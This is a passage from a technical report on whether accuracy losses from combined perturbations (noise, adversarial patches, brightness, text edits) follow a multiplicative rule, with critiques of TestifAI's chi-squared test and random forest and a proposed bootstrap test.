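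The paper also gives accuracies for single changes, but these can't be multiplied to predict the combined accuracy because the classifiers had different training data. On SVHN, standard training gave 30.5% for brighter images, 55.9% for higher contrast, and 54.9% for both changes together. The classifier in the brightness test had trained only on dark images, while the one in the combined test had trained on images that were dark or low in contrast, which could include bright ones. The combined accuracy therefore doesn't show that raising the contrast offset most of the accuracy lost to brightening.

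The SVHN test images also differ between conditions, because the researchers sorted existing photographs by brightness and contrast instead of altering the same photographs in different ways. They did apply pairs of corruptions directly to the ImageNet pictures, but there too the single-corruption results come from a separate experiment. Those results are 20.9% for snow alone and 26.9% for brightness alone, both far below the 53.3% for the two together. The researchers report no clean accuracy alongside the combined results for either dataset.

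*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) gives another version of the SVHN experiments, in which a standard classifier's accuracy on the change from low to high contrast is 35.2%, compared with 55.9% in the 2020 paper. These accuracies have the same label but differ by more than 20 points, so completing one study's table with figures from another can be misleading.

### Adversarial patches with noise

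That problem arises with the most recent of these datasets. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images from 100 classes. They added one of ten adversarial patches, which are small designs that cover part of the picture, and then combined the patches with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise at severity 2. Earlier work had optimised the patches against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Kumar and Agarwal did not adjust them for the noise or for the other seven networks, so for this purpose the patches behave more like fixed corruptions than like a new attack on each image.

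The reported accuracies cover clean images, images with a patch, and images with both a patch and noise, but not images with noise alone. These three figures determine what the noise-only accuracy would have to be for each rule to hold. Under the product rule, it is joint accuracy times clean accuracy, divided by patch accuracy. Under the additive rule, it is joint accuracy plus the loss from the patch. The table gives both values for five of the classifiers with Gaussian noise.

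| Classifier | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise | Noise alone, if the product holds | Noise alone, if losses add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 8.7% | 49.7% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 6.9% | 11.6% | 38.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 26.7% | 41.5% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 67.0% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 70.2% | 70.7% |

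If ResNet-18's accuracy under noise alone is above 8.7%, the pair is synergistic. Barbato and colleagues give noise-only accuracies for three of the other architectures, but only by noise type, not by severity. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 (with V1 weights) keeps 46.8% of its clean accuracy, VGG-16 keeps 30.7% and Swin-Tiny keeps 64.2%. Multiplying these shares by the patch accuracies gives a rough prediction of accuracy under both perturbations.

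Severity 2 is milder than the average of ImageNet-C's five levels, so these shares are probably too low. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), a ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all the corruptions, was 55.0% at severity 2 and 45.8% across the five levels, a ratio of 1.2. The next table also shows the predictions multiplied by 1.2.

| Classifier | Product, borrowed noise figure | Product, adjusted for severity | Measured |
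|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 14.2% | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.5% | 34.2% | 19.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | 53.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |

For VGG-16 and ResNet-50, measured accuracy is well below both predictions, which suggests synergy. The unadjusted figures give the same result for shot and impulse noise. For Swin-Tiny, the adjusted prediction is so close to the measurement that a slightly different adjustment could move it above or below.

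These estimates have serious weaknesses. The 100 classes seem easier than the full set of 1,000, since VGG-16's clean accuracy is 78.3% on them and 71.4% in the tests by Barbato and colleagues. Dividing by clean accuracy corrects for this only if noise removes the same share of accuracy from easy and hard classes. The two studies may also have used different weights for the same architecture. The factor of 1.2 comes from one network and from all corruptions together, but accuracy may fall faster with severity under noise than under other corruptions, such as a brightness change. "Severity 2" may not mean the same strength of noise in both studies. If Kumar and Agarwal's noise was much stronger, the apparent synergy could disappear.

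None of these sources has a noise-only figure for ResNet-18. A noise-only accuracy of 8.7% would be surprisingly low, given that VGG-16 averages 21.9% under Gaussian noise on the harder 1,000-class set. Synergy is therefore likely for ResNet-18 too, but confirming it would take one more test on the same 5,000 images.

Kumar and Agarwal write that impulse noise was consistently the most destructive type and infer that it interacts more severely with the patches. Swin-Tiny is an exception, with 66.1% accuracy under a patch and impulse noise but 64.2% under a patch and shot noise. Supporting the inference also requires the missing column of accuracies under noise alone, because impulse noise may do more damage by itself, as it did in the single-corruption tests on all three architectures that the two studies share.

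The patches' attack success rates give more direct evidence of interaction. These rates probably count only the images to which the model gives the patch's target label. They can't count every error, because the patches remove 26% of ResNet-50's clean accuracy but have a success rate of only 7.0% against it. Adding Gaussian noise raises that rate to 27.7%.

If the ten patches aim at ten different labels, noise alone could produce the intended label in at most 10% of cases on average, because a noisy image without a patch can get only one label. Adding the 7.0% for the patches alone gives 17.0%. In at least a tenth of cases, then, the intended label would have appeared only when patch and noise were both present. This may be because noise obscures the rest of the image and leaves less evidence for other labels.

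This result shows an interaction in the model's answers, but not necessarily in its accuracy. Noise alone may already have caused errors on those images, in which case the patch only replaced one wrong label with another. It also shows that noise did not destroy these patches the way it destroyed many of the finer adversarial patterns in the 2016 experiments.

### Do more robust models fit the product better?

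The two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, lost far less accuracy than the convolutional networks under a patch and noise. Their results also look closer to the product rule's predictions, but this is almost guaranteed because the patches affected them so little. If ViT-B/16's accuracy were 70% under noise alone, the additive rule would predict 67.6% for the combination, the product rule 68.0% and the minimum rule 70%. If ResNet-18's accuracy under noise alone were 50%, the predictions would be 3.7%, 19.6% and 29.8%. The patch study therefore can't show which of the three rules the transformers follow.

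A fairer comparison would use perturbations that hurt both architectures, such as patches optimised against the transformers. The results from Press and colleagues are a partial substitute, because they chose pairs of corruptions that were about as hard for a ResNet-50 as single corruptions at the highest severity. The ResNet-50 was 18.0% accurate on the single corruptions and 17.3% on the pairs, while a vision transformer was 40.1% and 42.0% accurate. The transformer's advantage was about the same in both cases, so there is no sign that it did especially badly or especially well on combinations.

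Convolutional networks that are more accurate on clean images don't reliably resist corruption better. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes from AlexNet to ResNet in relative corruption robustness, which measures how much accuracy a network loses compared with its own accuracy on clean images. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests, adding Gaussian noise to patched images left AlexNet with 24% of the accuracy it had with the patch alone and ResNet-18 with only 11%, although ResNet-18 was more accurate on both clean images and images with only the patch.

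The five networks tested on ImageNetC-mixed share an architecture, so comparing them isolates the effect of training. Each lost between 8.6 and 10.7 points of accuracy from single corruptions to mixtures. HA was the most accurate on both, but its mixture accuracy was the lowest relative to the product of its single-corruption accuracies, under either assumption about the new corruptions. If anything, its training improved mixture accuracy slightly less than the product rule would predict from its gains on single corruptions. HA differs from the other networks by only about three to six points on this relative measure, and the difference could come from the four corruptions without single-corruption accuracies.

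The clearest evidence that models differ in how corruptions combine comes from Mason and colleagues. All three of their methods scored close to the maximum on single corruptions, so smaller losses on each corruption alone can't explain the modular network's advantage on combinations. Training and architecture can change the combined effect even when accuracy on single corruptions barely changes.

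## Testing the product rule and predicting untested combinations

Three perturbations, each either absent or at one of five levels, give 6³ = 216 settings: one clean, 15 with a single perturbation, 75 with two and 125 with all three. If the product rule held, a tester could run the clean test and the 15 single tests, then calculate the other 200 results from those 16. TestifAI, a method by Arif and colleagues, is designed to predict untested combinations whether or not the rule holds.

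### How TestifAI makes predictions

TestifAI's robustness score for a setting σ, written r_σ, is the single accuracy if σ has one perturbation and the joint accuracy if it has more. Arif and colleagues describe three ways to predict the score for three perturbations:

- If every pair of perturbations passes a test of independence, multiply the three single accuracies.
- If only some pairs pass, multiply the independent parts. For example, if blur is independent of both noise and contrast, but noise and contrast depend on each other, multiply the accuracy under blur by the measured joint accuracy under noise and contrast.
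- Otherwise, train a predictive model on the results for single perturbations and pairs.

The test of independence is a chi-squared test, which adds up the squared gaps between measured and predicted scores:

χ² = Σ (r̂_σ − r_σ)² / (r_σ(1 − r_σ)/N).

Here r̂_σ is the measured score, r_σ is the score predicted by multiplication, and N is the number of inputs. Each term is the square of the gap between the two scores, measured in standard errors. If the predictions are right, the total should be close to the number of settings in the sum. For 75 pairs, it should exceed 96 only 5% of the time.

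The test also needs enough inputs for the normal distribution to be a good approximation. The condition is

N > 9 × max{(1 − r_σ)/r_σ, r_σ/(1 − r_σ)}.

A predicted score of 50% needs only ten inputs, but a score of 99% needs 892.

The version of TestifAI that Arif and colleagues evaluate uses the predictive model directly. It tests the classifier under all 91 settings with at most two perturbations, then trains a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, on the results. Each training example records a setting and whether the classifier was right on one input under that setting. Each tree sorts the settings into groups using yes/no questions, such as whether the blur severity is above 2. A tree's prediction for a new setting is the average result of the training examples in the same group.

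### Errors and savings

Arif and colleagues tested the method on four vision tasks and one language task. The main experiments used the first three perturbations in each row of the table, and a larger experiment added the fourth.

| Task | Model | Perturbations | Inputs | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-5 | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear | 10,000 | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG, contrast | 10,000 | 61.6% |
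| Driving scenes | YOLOv11s | Shift, scale, contrast, brightness | 1,000 | 73.2% |
| Traffic signs | CNN-SE | Darkening, codec error, blur, exposure | 12,630 | 83% |
| Matching questions | RoBERTa | Synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation | 1,000 | 58% |

Skipping the 125 triple settings saves 58% in every task. The rest of the saving comes from stopping tests early. TestifAI processes inputs in batches of 100 and stops once the last few batches differ in accuracy by less than 0.005. Accuracy on 100 inputs is always a whole-number percentage, so a test stops only when those batches have identical accuracies. This is most likely when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, so the savings would be smaller for a classifier whose accuracy stays in between.

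Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error of less than 7% for combinations of three and four perturbations. More than 90% of the errors for individual settings were within ten percentage points. But that figure covers all 216 settings, including those used to train the forest, where errors should be close to zero. By this report's calculation, up to 17% of the predictions for the 125 other settings could therefore have been off by more than ten points.

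The hardest query was for the average accuracy over the 27 settings in which all three perturbations had a severity of at least 3. The largest error on any task was 10.9 percentage points. Errors on individual settings could be larger, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the average.

With four perturbations there are 1,296 settings, of which only 171 have two perturbations or fewer. The forest's mean squared error was about as low as with three perturbations. Training also on some of the settings that combine three of the four perturbations reduced the error further.

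The errors were larger and more variable for digits and traffic signs than for the other tasks. Arif and colleagues explain that the "multiplicative effect of composite perturbations on accuracy becomes less predictable" as combinations grow more complex and severe. However, they don't report how accurate the product rule's predictions were at any severity.

### The missing comparison

They also don't report the result of the chi-squared test for any of the five tasks. They compare the forest with forests trained on randomly chosen settings, which needed more data to match its accuracy, but not with the plain product. Without that comparison, readers can't judge whether an aggregate error of 7% is an improvement, since multiplication might give an error of 20%, or of 5% with a sixth as many tests.

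The comparison would need no new model runs, because Arif and colleagues measured every setting to check the forest's predictions. It would also need none for their later tool, TESTNAV, because they ran an image classifier on 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet pictures under all 1,296 combinations of speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation. TESTNAV searches those combinations for ones that greatly reduce the classifier's performance while leaving the picture close to the original. It doesn't predict accuracy from tests of single perturbations.

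The forest may do badly on severe combinations because each prediction is an average of results from the 91 training settings, so it can't be lower than the lowest accuracy among them. Suppose clean accuracy is 95%, each of three perturbations leaves 80% at its highest severity, and the normalised product is exactly right. The harshest pairs then leave 67.4%, which is the lowest accuracy the forest could predict, and the harshest triple leaves 56.7%. The forest would overestimate accuracy under that triple by at least 10.6 points, while multiplication would predict it exactly. It is unclear whether the 0.109 error was an overestimate, because the paper defines error as predicted minus actual accuracy but then describes positive errors as underestimates.

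The forest's settings raise two further doubts. Random forests usually give each tree a different random sample of the data and let it consider only a random subset of the variables at each split, so that the trees make different mistakes. Arif and colleagues turned off both kinds of randomness, which should make the 100 trees nearly identical. They also chose the settings that gave the lowest error on a sample of real triple results, so the reported errors on triples may be slightly too low. A tester who had run only single and pair tests couldn't choose settings this way.

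### Why the chi-squared test can mislead

The chi-squared test, applied as proposed, would reject independence even for two perturbations that do nothing. It uses raw products as the predicted scores, and in that case they fall below clean accuracy by 14.6 points for the driving-scene model and 1.6 points for the digit classifier. With 1,000 driving images and 10,000 digits, those gaps are almost ten and about nine standard errors (calculated for this text). Using the normalised product solves this problem, but others remain.

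The formula treats the predicted score as a known number, when in practice it comes from measured accuracies that have sampling errors of their own. It also ignores the fact that testers normally use the same images for every setting. Suppose a model has perfect clean accuracy and two independent perturbations each leave 80% of 1,000 images correct. The formula puts the standard error of the gap at 1.5 points. The true value depends on how the tester chose the images:

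- With fresh images for each of the three measurements, it is 2.1 points, because the errors in the single accuracies add to the error in the joint accuracy. The test then rejects a correct product rule too often.
- With the same images throughout, and no interaction on any image, it is only 0.5 points, because an unusually easy sample raises the measured joint accuracy and the prediction together. A real gap of two points would be four standard errors, but the formula would count it as 1.3.

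Sharing images also makes the gaps for different pairs rise and fall together, but the chi-squared distribution applies only if they vary independently. If all 75 gaps were perfectly correlated, the chance of a false alarm would be about 26% instead of 5%, even with the correct standard error for each gap.

The test also checks whether the product is exactly right, but a tester only needs to know whether it is close enough. With 10,000 images and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points. If the product were wrong by half a point for each of 75 pairs, the χ² total would average about 150, well above the threshold of 96. With 1,000 images, the same errors would give an average of about 82, and the rule would usually pass. The result would depend on the size of the test set, even though an error of half a point makes no practical difference at either size.

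The total can also hide a large error in one pair. If 74 predictions were right and one were off by four standard errors (6.3 percentage points with 1,000 images and 50% accuracy), the set would still pass more than half the time.

### What image-by-image results add

A better test records the result for every image. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, show why with an example of four questions about pictures. A model answers questions 1 and 2 correctly when the picture is altered, and questions 1 and 3 when the wording is altered. With both changes, it might answer questions 1 and 3 correctly, or questions 2 and 3. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but only the first includes question 1, the one question the model answered correctly under each change alone.

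Their experiment applied this idea to 1,500 questions and four models that take both images and text. Each question had one clean version, 20 versions with an altered picture, 20 with altered wording, and 400 that paired each of those pictures with each of those wordings.

Every altered picture appears with every altered wording, so the average accuracies are enough to calculate each rule's average prediction. The table gives these predictions, calculated for this report assuming that the two kinds of change do equal damage. Unequal damage would bring the product rule's prediction closer to the additive rule's. The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly in the clean version and in all 40 versions with a single change.

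| Model | Clean | Average single | Product | Additive rule | Measured joint | Fail in at least one combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33% | 40.00% | 38.71% | 38.67% | 38.58% | 61% |
| LLaVA | 69.13% | 67.90% | 66.69% | 66.67% | 66.63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.47% | 69.38% | 67.35% | 67.29% | 67.28% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.60% | 74.28% | 72.98% | 72.96% | 72.96% | 26% |

The product is within 0.13 points of the measured average for every model, but this is little evidence for multiplication because the additive rule fits equally well. Despite the close fit on average, between a fifth and three fifths of the questions that passed every single-perturbation test failed in at least one combination, since each had 400 chances to fail. When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% failed again, while less than 1% of similar cases that had passed failed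 when rerun.

### A sounder test

Someone who wants to know whether the product rule is good enough for two image perturbations, A and B, could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the severities and the largest acceptable error in advance. The severities should be harsh enough to separate the rival rules. With 90% clean accuracy, two perturbations that each cost 20 points put the product 4.4 points above the additive rule.
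2. Make five versions of every image: clean, A alone, B alone, A then B, and B then A. Use the same random noise values in the single and joint versions, and repeat with several sets of values.
3. Record whether the model is right on each version of each image.
4. For images that the model labels correctly when clean, calculate the dependence and interaction terms for each order. If there are few possible answers, repeat the calculation with the correction for guessing.
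5. Draw a random sample of images, with replacement, equal in size to the original set. Each image brings all its results with it. Recalculate everything, including the product, and repeat about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the values form a confidence interval.
6. Accept the rule if the whole interval lies within the acceptable error, and reject it if the whole interval lies outside. If the interval crosses the limit, use more images.

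The resampling in step 5, called a bootstrap, accounts for both shared images and errors in the prediction. Wan and Wang resample groups of questions about the same picture, because results for those questions may be related. *Modality Fault Lines* resamples whole examples after averaging the results from up to three random versions of each corruption.

In the earlier 1,000-image example, the normalised product predicted 504 survivors, 560 images survived each perturbation alone, and 470 survived both together. The table gives approximate 95% intervals in percentage points of accuracy, calculated for this text on the assumption that all 470 joint survivors were among the 560.

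| | Estimate | Interval with 1,000 images | Interval with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | +5.6 | +4.4 to +6.8 | +5.2 to +6.0 |
| Interaction | −9.0 | −10.8 to −7.2 | −9.6 to −8.4 |
| Net error of the product | −3.4 | −5.6 to −1.2 | −4.1 to −2.7 |

If the tester can accept an error of five points, 1,000 images aren't enough to decide whether the product is close enough to use. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, it is clearly inexact but close enough. The tester would also know that this closeness depends on two larger effects partly cancelling.

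*Modality Fault Lines* also uses McNemar's test, which compares two sets of right and wrong answers on the same examples by counting only the examples where they differ. The same method could test for interaction by comparing two counts. The first is the number of images that survive each perturbation alone but fail under the two combined, and the second is the number that fail under at least one alone but survive the two combined. In the example, these counts are 90 and zero.

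Someone should look at a sample of the combined images before any of this, since a change that makes a picture unrecognisable no longer counts as a perturbation here. The severity numbers are a poor guide to how much a combination changes the images. Arif and colleagues compared two altered driving scenes using KID, which measures how far a set of images has moved from the originals. A combination of four perturbations with severities 1, 1, 3 and 5 scored 0.043, while three with severities 1, 4 and 5 scored 0.088, about twice as far, although both sets of severities add up to 10.

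### Interaction depends on the scale

Statisticians often study combined effects by fitting a regression model with an interaction term. Let a be 1 if perturbation A is present and 0 if not, and define b in the same way for B. A log-linear model for the probability p of a correct answer is

log p = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃ab.

The last term applies only when both perturbations are present. If β₃ is zero, each perturbation multiplies accuracy by a fixed factor, and the model gives exactly the normalised product. A negative β₃ means synergy, and a positive one means antagonism.

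Logistic regression is more common for right-or-wrong outcomes, partly because its predictions stay between 0 and 1. It replaces log p with log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If its interaction term is zero, each perturbation multiplies the odds rather than the accuracy by a fixed factor.

The earlier model has an accuracy of 90% on clean inputs, 72% under A alone and 54% under B alone. Its odds of a correct answer are therefore 9 when clean, 2.57 under A and 1.17 under B. If the effects of A and B on the odds multiply, the joint odds are 2.57 × 1.17 / 9 = 0.335, which is an accuracy of 25.1%. The table compares this prediction with those of the other rules when the measured joint accuracy is 40%. All the figures are illustrative and were calculated for this report.

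| "No interaction" means | Predicted joint accuracy | A measured 40% is |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of accuracy add | 36.0% | Better than predicted |
| Surviving shares multiply | 43.2% | Worse than predicted |
| Odds multiply | 25.1% | Better than predicted |

The interaction term in a logistic regression, whether significant or zero, is therefore not evidence for or against the product rule. The two models' predictions differ even when accuracy is high. If the error rate is 1% on clean images, 2% under A and 3% under B, the product rule predicts about 4% under both. Logistic regression without interaction predicts 5.9%, because it multiplies the odds of an error by about two for A and about three for B.

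Each scale corresponds to a different assumption about margins. If disturbances add, the log-linear model needs no interaction term when margins are exponentially distributed, which is when the product rule is exact. The logistic model needs none when margins follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution, because the log odds then fall linearly with the total disturbance.

Regression can also use pair results to predict triples. Write J_AB for joint accuracy under A and B, and similarly for the other pairs. If the log-linear model includes interactions between pairs but none that needs all three perturbations, it predicts

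joint accuracy under A, B and C = c × J_AB × J_AC × J_BC / (A × B × C).

This uses the same 91 tests as TestifAI, so it would be another natural method to compare with the forest. It is not always better than the plain product. The next table, also calculated for this report, compares the methods for a model with 95% accuracy on clean inputs and 80% under each of three perturbations alone. It assumes that each perturbation is at the highest severity tested and that the perturbations don't interact.

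| Which images fail | True joint accuracy | Normalised product | Pair formula | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each perturbation | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | At least 67.4% |
| The same images every time | 80.0% | 56.7% | 95.0% | At least 80.0% |

In the second row, the pair formula predicts that three perturbations together do no damage at all, because it counts their overlap as a separate benefit for each of the three pairs. The logistic version makes the same prediction. Adding more interaction terms therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions for untested combinations, and any such formula needs to be checked against a few measured triples.

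The failure-prediction model that Sobolewski and colleagues trained for robots does not require choosing a scale in advance. When several corruptions occurred together, its average error was 0.101 for the OpenVLA policy and 0.064 for π0.5. However, it has to learn from examples how corruptions combine, which the product rule specifies with a formula.

### Covering combinations without predicting them

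Combinatorial testing aims instead to find failures with as few tests as possible. It relies on the observation that most software failures need only a few conditions to occur together. A pairwise test set includes every pair of values at least once. For a program with four settings of three values each, nine tests can do this, while testing every combination takes 81. For three perturbations at six levels, 36 of the 216 combinations are enough (calculated for this text).

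In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) applied this method to three networks that choose a car's steering angle from camera images. They started with 70 changes, ten versions each of blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scale, shear and shift. For each of 19 road images, they kept only the changes that individually moved every network's steering angle by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. They then combined these changes in pairwise test sets, usually about 121 tests per image.

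For one image, 29 of the 121 combinations moved the steering angle of a network called Autumn by more than the limit, and 95 did so for another network, Chauffeur. Each change had passed alone, so multiplying the pass rates would predict no failures. The combinations probably failed because small shifts accumulated, as with the weak oestrogen-like chemicals. The order of the changes made little difference in these tests.

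Pairwise test sets don't estimate accuracy for the combinations they leave out, and other methods sometimes find more failures. Wan and Wang compared several ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations for each question. They measured the share of vulnerable questions that each method found. A question was vulnerable if it passed every test of a single perturbation but failed under at least one combination. For the two Qwen models, pairwise sets found 53% and 57% on average. Starting with the highest severities found 65% and 68%, and starting with the combinations that had caused the most failures in other models found 80% for both. The last method needs complete results from those other models, so it suits teams that test one model after another.

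Testing only at high severities misses some failures. Of the Qwen questions that passed every single-perturbation test and all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed a milder combination. In Wan and Wang's design, the random edits differ between levels, so a milder version can alter a word that the stronger one leaves unchanged. *Modality Fault Lines* found that, under heavy visual noise, all 14 of its models were less accurate with mildly corrupted text than with heavily corrupted text. Multiplying the single-perturbation accuracies can reproduce this pattern only if mild text corruption also lowers accuracy more than heavy corruption when applied alone.
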